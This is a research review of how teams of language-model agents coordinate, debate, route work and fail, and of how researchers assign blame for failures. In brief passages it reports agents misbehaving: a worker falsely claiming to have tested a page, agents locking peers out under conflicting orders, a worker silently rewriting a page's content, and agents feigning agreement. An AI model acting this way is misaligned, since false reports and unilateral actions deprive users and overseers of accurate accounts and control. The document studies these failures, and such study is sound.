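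When a question has a correct answer, agents often do agree, but sometimes on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated difficult exam questions for four rounds. They agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they had initially disagreed. A majority vote after debate was still more accurate than the other standard methods in the study, including a vote without debate. The risk is greatest when a program stops the debate and acts as soon as all the agents agree.

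*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of communication by comparing three agents that debate with three that reconsider their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. In tests of three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The share of questions with unanimous wrong answers was also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate than with separate reconsideration.

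Agreement among the debaters therefore says less than it seems to. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0 they count as three, and with ρ = 1 as one. On questions that the agents initially disputed, twelve rounds of debate reduced n to between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. A value of 1.05 corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, so a second and third vote add almost nothing.

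Mansuri and colleagues offer a simple model of when a correct minority can win. Suppose nearly every agent is wrong. In each round, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. An agent that hides its view comes to adopt the majority's answer with probability a. Open disagreement makes others reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. The correct minority grows if it gains more from open disagreement than it loses through silence:

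(1 − c)γ > c·a, or c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority can win only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. In the experiments, discussion generally helped less the further a group's rate of hiding was above its threshold, although one of the four sets of tasks showed no clear pattern. Telling agents to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed reduced hiding and made discussion more useful. But the model leaves out new evidence, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries came when agents brought private clues into the discussion.

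An agent may also agree with its peers only outwardly. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports experiments in which scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Some agents switched to that answer, but measurements inside the models still detected the fact behind their original one. Agents that give a unanimous answer can therefore seem to agree more than they do.

Following other agents can help. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) finds that when at least one agent has the correct answer, helpful changes outnumber harmful ones. The outcome depends largely on who has the better information. In the experiments in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one misinformed agent could persuade the others in a debate but was outvoted when they voted. Debate beat voting only when the misinformed agents were the majority. This fits the hiring panel example, where the panel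 can find the right candidate by exchanging notes but not by voting.

### Agents that avoid joint work

Agents can reduce their need for messages by working in separate files. In Anthropic's 12-hour game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly did this, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. In groups of 80, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared program), respectively, but merged few of them and often abandoned those that conflicted.

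Anthropic measures sharing by asking what proportion of each file other agents wrote, and giving more weight to files that the agent mostly wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has a score of

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

An agent that never touches a shared file scores zero.

A low score isn't necessarily bad, since programmers often divide work by file to avoid conflicts. But dividing work this way doesn't remove the dependencies between files, as the library's empty table shows. Every model's games were poor, so the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to better programs.

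Anthropic also varied the instructions. In one version it told the agents to form teams. In another it specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third it named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions made little difference. Giving one agent a title and the right to hand out work evidently wasn't enough to make these agents combine their work well.

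### Checks that nobody makes

Someone could still have caught the library's empty table by opening the finished page. Each agent may leave that check to the others because its own part works. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people are less likely to act on a problem in a group than alone.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

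No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating just 27 of those and discharging everyone else would cost an average of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues scored safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In the basic team, the manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers shared a workspace but couldn't send messages. The experimenters then added a group chat, a written safety specification, a safety lead, or both the specification and the lead. The table gives the change in safety score from the basic team, in percentage points. Most figures come from about 25 to 45 runs.

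| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |

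The group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did nothing for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. It let the programmers report problems, but nobody had the job of looking for them. Reviews didn't reliably help either, whether the programmers reviewed each other's parts, the manager reviewed them all, or each programmer had a separate reviewer. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system made no dependable difference, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for it. A likely reason is that each review concerned one part, while the failure appeared only when someone ran all the parts together on real patients.

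The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, had to make sure the finished system met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. This gave one agent both a reason to test the whole program and the authority to fix what it found, which the chief executive in the game experiment apparently lacked. For the library, the equivalent would be an agent that opens the page as a member with loans and may edit either the server function or the page.

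Srinivasan and colleagues also had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, saw that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the basic team. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they statistically explain 84% of it. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the experimenters chose the type of team but didn't control whether its agents ran a test. The safety document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and probably just made them more cautious.

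A program can also score higher on safety without being better overall. Treating every patient, for example, would catch all the sepsis cases but cost four times the intended amount. A single agent is a useful comparison because it shows how the same model balances safety and cost when one agent is responsible for both.

The evidence for a safety lead is weaker on the study's other programming task, writing a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. On this task, a single agent scored 12.4 points higher than the basic team. Adding a safety lead raised the team's score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The document raised it by 5.3 points, and the two together raised it by 8.5. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap between the single agent and the team, a share that wasn't statistically significant. A named lead is therefore a promising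 remedy for missed checks, but it works best with a written goal and may do little without one.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

Several of these failures are less common with newer models. Mythos 5 groups solved more than twice as many hidden-profile tasks as groups of any other Claude model tested. Sonnet 5 agents could share files and still merge their work, and Gemini 4 Argon agents organised a joint search without being told to. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents received contradictory orders about which language to rewrite a program in. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or without a settlement.

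But progress isn't steady, and a model that is stronger alone isn't always better in a team. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap between a single agent and a team on the sepsis task but the smallest, about 3 points, on the news task. In the experiment with hidden functions, agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 posted nothing, although other recent models did. Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped groups more with a model's reasoning turned off, because the agents then privately held on to their own answers and more often corrected a wrong consensus.

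Anthropic believes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", but its hidden-profile results also fit a more optimistic reading, in which models improve suddenly once they pass some level of ability. One model's success isn't enough to show which view is right, and even Mythos 5 groups failed in about 15% of episodes that a single agent with all the facts would nearly always get right. There is less evidence about debate. Batra and colleagues measured lost independence in small open models, and nobody has yet repeated those measurements with models like Mythos 5.

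## How an orchestrator assigns work and where it goes wrong

An orchestrator can prevent some of the failures described in the previous section, because one agent reads the whole request and decides what every other agent needs to know. But the team then depends heavily on that agent, and one of its mistakes can reach all the workers. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes four kinds of multi-agent system and attributes most failures to the orchestrator and only 32.4% to the workers.

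### One orchestrator, step by step

Most orchestrators read the request, split it, choose a worker for each part, write the briefs, set the order, watch progress, and finally check and combine the results. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) documents these steps for a Microsoft Research system of the same name, which ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model now several generations old.

Magentic-One's orchestrator directs four workers: one operates a web browser, one opens files, one writes code and one runs it. The code writer starts a new standalone program each time, so the system would struggle to add a page to the library's existing program. But the same loop would work with workers for the server, the page and the tests.

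Before planning, the orchestrator fills in a task ledger with four lists: facts it has been given or has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. For the library, it might list the members' wish for a loans page as given and the layout of the database as something to look up. It might also guess that a return date is stored. Guesses have their own list so that agents don't treat them as facts.

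The orchestrator then reads a short description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary language, with a worker named for each step. Nobody has to follow the plan exactly. It serves as a hint for the next stage, a loop in which the orchestrator answers five questions on every pass:

1. Is the request complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which worker should act next?
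5. What instruction should that worker get?

Fourney and colleagues call the answers the progress ledger. The fourth answer determines which worker acts next and, because only one acts at a time, the order of work. The fifth is that worker's brief. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the count passes two, it leaves the loop, considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the workers also clear their contexts. When the orchestrator judges the request complete, or the team reaches a limit on time or attempts, it reviews the transcript and reports an answer or its best guess.

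When Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with one that only picked the next worker, performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. The replacement had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or written instructions, so we can't tell from this test which of these mattered. Later systems have kept the ledgers. *Magentic-UI* (2025) uses a progress ledger but asks the user to approve each new plan, and *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a task ledger that records each task's owner and status.

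### Five kinds of misdirection

An orchestrator can misdirect work in five ways. The table gives an example of each from the library, next to a similar error that a worker could make on a well-assigned task.

| Kind | The orchestrator's mistake | A worker's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong split | Nobody gets the job of making sure that members see only their own loans | The server worker has that job, but its code sends everyone's loans |
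| Wrong worker | The server function goes to a worker that can only edit pages | The server worker writes a function that crashes |
| Wrong or incomplete brief | The page worker's brief leaves out the field name `due` | The brief says `due`, but the page looks for `due_date` |
| Wrong order | The test worker has to run its tests before the server function exists | The test worker starts at the right time but tests the wrong function |
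| Stopping or combining too early | The orchestrator reports success without opening the page | The page worker reports that it tested the page, but it didn't |

The two columns separate worker errors from other errors. An error is the worker's if a competent worker that followed the brief exactly would have produced what the job needed.

Recent studies contain examples of all five. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), which sorts 804 failures from teams of coding agents, describes a main agent that divided the work but left a critical component without an owner. The same study counts 128 cases in which a worker's run ended too early. A wrong split can also mean splitting a job that one agent should have kept, as happened with the crafting tasks in Kim and colleagues' study. *E³-Orch* (2026) shows an example of wrong order, in which a plan for a mathematics problem had a circular dependency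 and some steps could never start because each was waiting for another. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

Sometimes the orchestrator and a worker are both at fault. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who could no longer find some changes to a website and wanted them merged into the main version. The orchestrator split the job into three parts. Two workers returned general Git tutorials without looking at the user's files. The third found the missing changes, but they conflicted with the main version of a biography page. The worker resolved the conflict by rewriting the text, which changed the page's description of its subject. The result failed an automatic check. The worker was wrong to rewrite the text, but the orchestrator had also used two of its three assignments for generic advice and had not asked any worker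 to compare the merged page with the originals.

How researchers label such a case affects how much they blame the orchestrator. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o sort failed runs into four causes: context missing from a brief, combining results before the final calculation, the wrong output format, and splitting the task too much or too little. They used the labels to improve the orchestrator's instructions. The list has no entry for a worker's own mistake, so counts based on it would overstate the orchestrator's share. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), someone must reconstruct the full reasoning trace afterwards to tell a bad split from a worker's error or a faulty handover.

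### Why work goes to the wrong worker

Misrouting becomes more likely as the list of workers grows and their jobs overlap. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested this with the catalogue of a commercial office assistant, which has 110 agents and 584 tools in total. A model chose the tools to handle each request. This was easy when the request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail". The main test used requests that only described a need, such as emailing the team about a deadline.

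They scored the choices by precision P, the share of chosen tools that were valid, and recall R, the share of valid tools that the model chose. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58.2% with 10 agents to 42.1% with all 110. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got worse. Part of the problem was finding the right tool in a long list. But when Gillespie and Perry gave the model a list of only 20 tools that included every valid one, F1 still fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the catalogue grew. Some of that drop occurred because the number of valid tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2, and a model can more easily miss one of several. That doesn't explain why precision also fell in the main test, from 68% to 60%, which means a larger share of the tools the model chose were wrong.

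In 19% of its choices from the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 gave a specific request to a general-purpose agent. Longer descriptions with examples improved its choices between individual tools by less than one percentage point, which suggests that overlap between tools was a bigger problem than vague wording. If a proofreader and a paraphraser can both improve a sentence, fuller descriptions may not make clear which one the user wants. Even the three linguists who labelled real requests for the study often disagreed about which of several similar tools was best. Fourney and colleagues suspect that unneeded workers also lower performance by distracting the orchestrator.

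Misrouting also happens when the wording of a request doesn't match its intent. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared several routers on 26 short cases. Each router had to choose between calling a tool, running code, splitting the task and simply reasoning about it. A router that relied on keywords and flags was right in all 16 cases where these matched the intent and wrong in all 10 where they were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the task description, was right every time. A simple program that only compared the words of the description with an example text for each option was also right in those 10 cases. The keyword router therefore failed because of the cues it used, not because the tasks were hard. Chen and colleagues wrote the 10 cases to defeat it, so its 0% score on them doesn't indicate how often keyword routers fail in use.

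*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) reports routing errors in a system for monitoring computer networks and services. Users often phrase a request for data as "Show me ...", and the system's keyword rules send it to the agent that draws charts or to no agent. A language model routes most of these requests correctly, but the combined router uses the model only when no rule matches, so the rules override it on requests that it handles better.

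### When specialists pay

Specialists are worth having only if the orchestrator picks the right one often enough. Suppose a specialist completes a matching step 95% of the time and a mismatched step 40% of the time, while a generalist completes any step 88% of the time. These figures are made up for illustration. If the orchestrator chooses correctly with probability r, a step succeeds with probability

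0.95r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.40 + 0.55r.

This equals the generalist's 0.88 when r = 0.48/0.55, or about 0.873. Below that, the team would do better using a generalist for every step. The keyword router in Chen and colleagues' test was right in 62% of cases overall, which would give a step a 74% chance of success, but that test contains unusually many misleading cases.

The result is sensitive to how badly a mismatched specialist does. If s, m and g are the success rates of a matched specialist, a mismatched one and a generalist, the break-even point is

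r* = (g − m) / (s − m).

If a mismatched specialist succeeds 70% of the time instead of 40%, r* drops to 0.72. If it always fails, r* rises to 0.926. Overlap between workers therefore makes a wrong pick less harmful, since a proofreader may handle a job meant for the paraphraser quite well, but it also makes the right worker harder to pick.

Small differences per step add up over a long job. At r = 0.9, each step succeeds 89.5% of the time, so five steps in a row succeed 0.895⁵, or 57%, of the time. The five-step success rate is 53% for the generalist and would be 77% with perfect routing. Routing correctly nine times out of ten therefore gains about 4 of a possible 24 percentage points.

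This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that no agent recovers from a failure. If the orchestrator instead sends all five steps to the right specialists or all five to the wrong ones, the chance of success at r = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.95⁵ + 0.1 × 0.40⁵, or 70%. This is higher than with independent steps because the errors are concentrated in a few jobs that would probably have failed anyway.

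Recovery also changes the comparison. The table shows the chance of completing all five steps if a check catches half of all failures and allows one retry per step.

| | No check | Retry with the same worker | Retry after choosing a worker again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 53% | 71% | 71% |
| Specialists, r = 0.9 | 57% | 69% | 74% |
| Specialists, perfect routing | 77% | 88% | 88% |

The check helps both the specialists and the generalist, but if the task goes back to the same worker, the specialists fall behind. A mismatched specialist will probably fail again, while the generalist gets a second try at a task it can usually do. This raises the break-even point from 0.873 to about 0.91. A check helps a team of specialists most when it leads the orchestrator to reconsider its choice of worker.

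Chen and colleagues found something similar when they planted faults in the prompts of agents that carried out a chain of calculations. When the fault was an ambiguous instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached the right final result in 30% of runs. In a repeat with three models, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of runs and the more capable Opus 4.8 in only 10%. When the planted fault was premature action, no run recovered. Retrying while the fault was still in the prompt mostly reproduced the error. Each rate comes from 30 runs on artificial tasks, so the exact figures matter less than the failure of plain retries.

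*LLM-as-Code* (2026) concludes from this kind of compounding that a language model shouldn't control a job's loops, step order or stopping point, because ordinary software can do so without random errors. This is reasonable for steps with a known order but less convincing for the choice of worker, because the rule that sends "Show me ..." to the chart agent is also ordinary software.

### Briefs that leave out too much or include too much

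The right worker can still fail if its brief is poor. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can give each worker the information it needs and nothing more. Each of the 110 scenarios describes two to six workers and lists 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the model that writes the briefs but is no use to any worker. An answer key records which pieces each worker needs.

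In one version of the task, the model lists the pieces each worker should get. In the other, it writes the briefs, and a program checks which pieces they contain. An attempt passes only if every worker gets exactly the right pieces. Across 33 models and 14,520 attempts, the average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6-terra at 42.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, which is strong at programming, reached 13.9%.

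These rates make the briefs look worse than they were. When Opus 4.8 listed pieces, it included 95.3% of those that workers needed, and 94.3% of the pieces it assigned were right. But only 17.7% of those attempts passed, because each scenario involves many assignments and a single error fails the whole attempt.

The models often left out background that applies to several workers, apparently because it doesn't belong to any one of them. Depending on the team's design, they omitted it for 12% to 39% of the workers who produce something and 17% to 45% of those who review the results. In the library example, a model might ask a reviewer to check the loans table without explaining what the page is for.

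The models also gave workers information they didn't need. Attempts at the listing task averaged 2.18 leaks, where a leak is one unneeded piece of information given to one worker. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.49. In some leaks, the models confused which agents owned which file. In one team design, one pair of agents writes a plan and another pair writes the code, each pair in its own file. The models sent the instructions for one pair's file to the wrong agents about a quarter of the time.

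Some models assign information fairly well when they list it but not when they write briefs. GPT-5.4 passed 25.5% of the listing attempts and only 2.3% of the writing attempts. Its briefs included most of what workers needed, but it also copied the distractor into an average of 1.7 briefs per scenario, compared with 0.5 when it made lists. GPT-5.5 did better at writing than at listing, so not all language models have this weakness.

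The omissions are stronger evidence of bad briefing than the leaks, because extra information can help as well as harm. A programmer whose brief includes the private tests meant for a reviewer can write code that passes them without doing the job. But the coding agents in Mediratta and colleagues' study did much better on contradictory tasks when each could see the other's request, and a strict rule of giving each worker only what its own job requires might have kept those requests hidden.

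Sun and colleagues scored the briefs without running any workers, and they wrote the answer key themselves. A capable worker might find missing background in the project's files. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* gives some support for this, since incomplete briefs and missing interface agreements account for only 28 of the 804 failures it reports. The models in PerspectiveGap also now have successors.

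Briefs can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) finds that orchestrators passing search questions to a worker sometimes add details the user never gave about a book. A single agent may also add wrong details to its searches, but it can still see its earlier assumptions and what those searches returned, while a worker sees only the rewritten question. In one case the worker guessed the answer, 1913, and the orchestrator adopted it as final, so both share the blame.

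### What the orchestrator doesn't see

Fourney and colleagues compare Magentic-One's orchestrator to someone giving technical support by telephone. It decides what to do on a web page but can't operate the page itself, so it sends instructions to a worker and relies on the worker's report. Magentic-One's browser worker sends a screenshot with its description, but where workers return only a summary, the orchestrator has to judge from the summary whether the work is finished. When GPT-4o analysed Magentic-One's logs, the most common problem it found was repeating actions that had already failed, followed by accepting results without enough checking.

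An orchestrator may rely on a description of a file even when it could have a worker examine the original. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), some files come with a plausible but wrong text transcript. Managing agents used the transcript instead of sending the file to a worker that can process images or sound, and in one scenario took a wrong humidity reading from it. Convenience caused this misrouting, since the managing agents could read the transcript directly.

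Plans also go wrong because the orchestrator makes them before all the relevant facts are available. Suppose it tells the page worker that the database stores a return date. The server worker then finds that the database stores only the loan date, and that the loan period differs between books and films. The server function can calculate the return date, but a renewal changes it, so someone has to revise the page worker's brief to include a way to show the change. Magentic-One rewrites its plan only after the team stalls, so a false assumption that doesn't cause a stall may remain in the plan, although the orchestrator can still depart from the plan in an individual instruction. The managers in *ClawArena-Team* often failed to apply an update to work they had already finished.

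Sending out all the parts at once makes this worse. Cui and colleagues trained their orchestrator on 61,201 example runs. In 49.5% of them, it sends out all the parts in a single round, and in another 30.4% it assigns one part at a time and uses each result to write the next brief. Only 4.4% include a new plan after a failed check. A single round is efficient for short questions with independent parts, but in the library's case the page worker may have finished before anyone learns about renewals.

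Learning more during the job also has a drawback, because every report lengthens the orchestrator's context. Zhu and colleagues measure how uncertain an orchestrator is about which worker to choose, and model this uncertainty as the sum of two parts. One part oscillates and fades as the team solves the task, while the other grows with the logarithm of the number of steps as the context fills. They report that the curve fits their data, but it has six adjustable parameters and could fit many patterns, so a good fit is weak evidence for this explanation.

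Workers could correct some of these mistakes if they noticed them, but a worker that can't contact the others is unlikely to notice a bad split. Suppose members may see only their own loans. The orchestrator asks the server worker for a function that returns the loans for any member number, and asks the page worker for a page that sends the logged-in member's number. Both workers can do this perfectly and both parts can pass their own tests, but a member who changes the number in the request will still see someone else's loans. A ledger that requires an owner for every task doesn't help, because nobody listed the task of checking that the number belongs to the logged-in member.

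If the two workers could exchange messages, the page worker might or might not ask whether the server checks who is calling. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, a group chat helped teams running some models but not others.

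## How often orchestrators misdirect work and what corrects it

No reliable figure exists for how often orchestrators misdirect work. Two groups of researchers studied failed runs of Magentic-One or a close copy of it. One group blamed the orchestrator for most failures, while the other most often blamed the worker that operates the web browser. Some researchers avoid this dispute by planting known faults in a run, but the main test that does this for orchestration is small and artificial. Evidence about remedies is even scarcer. It suggests that checks work much better when the checker has a trusted result to compare with, and that long rounds of checking can make a team fail.

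### What the failure counts include

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which many researchers use to classify the failures of agent teams. Its data consists of over 1,600 traces from seven frameworks running on models such as GPT-4o. Human experts developed the list of failures and agreed closely when they applied it, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled most of the traces.

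The MAST taxonomy lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Problems in the system's design account for 44.2% of the labelled failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and poor checking or stopping for 23.5%. The table shows the kinds closest to misdirected work.

| Kind of failure | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| An agent steps outside its role | 1.5% |
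| An agent doesn't ask about unclear instructions | 6.8% |
| An agent withholds information that others need | 0.85% |
| An agent doesn't know when the job is finished | 12.4% |
| The team stops too early | 6.2% |

None of the 14 kinds of failure covers sending a task to the wrong worker. If an orchestrator gives the server function to a worker that can only edit pages, a labeller has to record a later symptom, such as a broken requirement. The first four rows add up to about 21%, but they mostly describe mistakes by the agent that received the instructions, so their total isn't an estimate of misdirection. The percentages are also shares of failures, and one run can contain several failures, so they don't show how often a team fails in a particular way.

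The mix of failures would probably differ in other teams. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets don't arise when each agent has its own context. Those three make up about 21% of the MAST failures.

Developers' problem reports also point to orchestration, but as part of a category broader than misdirected work. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) studied 944 reports from 21 projects and found that orchestration and execution issues were the most common type. In one example, a managing agent sent a dictionary to a tool that expected plain text. The data format was wrong, but the agent may well have chosen the right tool.

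### Blaming the orchestrator

Zhu and colleagues counted routing errors in four teams they built for research reports, programming, web browsing and document search. GPT-4o was the orchestrator, and the workers were GPT-4 or GPT-4o. People then read the failed runs and blamed either the orchestrator, for errors in planning or routing, or a worker, for errors in using tools.

The orchestrator's share of the blame averaged 67.7% across the four teams. It was highest, at 79.0%, in the document-search team, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its workers. The web-browsing team had the lowest share, at 63.8%. If the average gives each team equal weight, the other two were also at about 64%.

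Sorting failures into planning errors and tool errors may inflate the orchestrator's share. A worker that uses its tools correctly but misreads its brief has made neither kind of error, so it isn't clear where its failure belongs. Another reason, from Zhu and colleagues, is that an orchestrator can often work around a worker's failure but adds to its own load by doing so. If it then loses track of the job, the failure looks like the orchestrator's, even though a worker's mistake led to it.

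The model's age is a further limit, because the orchestrator's share of failures depends on how often both it and the workers make errors. Suppose 100 runs fail, 68 because of the orchestrator and 32 because of workers. A newer orchestrator that makes half as many errors would cause 34 failures, and its share would fall to 34/66, or 52%. If the workers also made half as many errors, the share would return to 68%, although the team would fail half as often. We therefore can't tell from the GPT-4o figures whether orchestrators or workers cause most failures in teams of current models.

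A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence that the orchestrator matters. They kept the same kind of workers and changed only the orchestrator's model, on 679 tasks with partly simulated tool results. Teams with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator completed 44.1% of the tasks, compared with 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.7% for GPT-5 and 7.4% for DeepSeek-R1. The highest success rate was about six times the lowest, and a stronger model wasn't always a better orchestrator. All four models now have successors.

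### How reliably anyone can assign blame

A failed run often contains several mistakes, so researchers need a rule for choosing the one to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced a set of 184 failed runs called Who&When. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

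where τ′ is the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. If several mistakes are decisive, the rule blames the earliest.

In the library example, the orchestrator might leave `due` out of the page worker's brief at step 3. At step 9 the page worker guesses `due_date` without opening the finished server code, and at step 14 the orchestrator reports success without opening the page. Correcting any one of these mistakes would have given the member a working page. The rule assigns the failure to step 3, the earliest mistake, though a developer might find step 14 the easiest to fix. Choosing the earliest mistake is a convention, and it tends to put the blame on the orchestrator because the orchestrator acts first.

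In the 58 runs of Magentic-One in Who&When, people blamed the browser worker more often than the orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues based their programming team on the same system and attributed most of its failures to the orchestrator. The studies used different rules for assigning blame, and probably a different mix of tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a developer who read only one of them could improve the wrong agent without knowing it.

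Assigning blame is slow, even for experts. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators spent 84 hours on the 184 runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Agreement can be higher on other tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of runs from a customer-service benchmark and 91.9% of runs from a coding benchmark. However, requiring only two of three annotators to agree is a fairly weak standard, and two people can make the same mistake.

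In the original Who&When study, the best language-model method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the step where the mistake occurred was right in 14.2%. Showing GPT-4o the whole run at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time usually worked best for finding the step. Combining the two on the Magentic-One runs found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the whole run at once, but used about 149,000 tokens per run instead of 17,000.

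Newer models are only slightly better at this. *DeFA* (2026) repeats the step-by-step method with three models on all 184 runs. The models named the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the exact step in 22% to 27%. The original results for GPT-4o work out to 28% to 35% for the agent and 13% to 20% for the step, depending on whether it was given the correct answer to the task. The newer models came within three steps of the right one about 60% of the time, which would narrow a person's search considerably.

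Models also sometimes disagree about the cause of a failure, as three did in *MAESTRO* (2026) when judging from the same final answers and the same correct answers. In *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), five openly available models reached F1 scores of only 14% to 38% when they labelled runs with the MAST categories. Cemri and colleagues had checked their labelling model against people, so their labels are probably better, but small differences between the MAST shares still deserve little weight.

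Hou and colleagues argue that looking for a single cause is part of the problem, since an early error often makes later ones more likely. Their method first prompts a model to list the errors it detects, then to look for others that usually follow from them. This raised F1 for four of the five models, by 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points.

These methods are more useful for improving a design than for repairing a run in progress. At 47% accuracy, an orchestrator that replaced the worker it blamed would replace the wrong one more than half the time. But errors in single cases can partly cancel out over many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the browser worker as the agent that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One. A developer with a few dozen failed runs could therefore use a model to decide which agent to improve first, then check a sample by hand.

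### Planting the fault

Another way to identify which agent caused a failure is to plant the error deliberately. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. *ReCast* (2026) counts 12,326 of these failed runs. The responsible agent and step are known in every case, but the planted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own.

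Identifying what caused a failure still seems to be harder in teams than in single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as "nearly saturated" on runs with one agent, and therefore uses only the 1,750 text runs with several agents. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed. A good score on it therefore doesn't show that a program could catch the error while the team is still working without raising too many false alarms.

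OrchestraBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues discussed in the previous section, also tests what happens after a planted fault. The full test had five faults, each run 30 times in two versions, one with plain arithmetic and one that presented the same calculations as a loan approval.

| Planted fault | Final result correct, arithmetic | Final result correct, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
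| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% |
| Agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, the agent could see the failure and do the calculation by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, the agent had to guess, and it guessed right about a third of the time. It had no clear sign of the last three faults and never recovered from them, even with retries.

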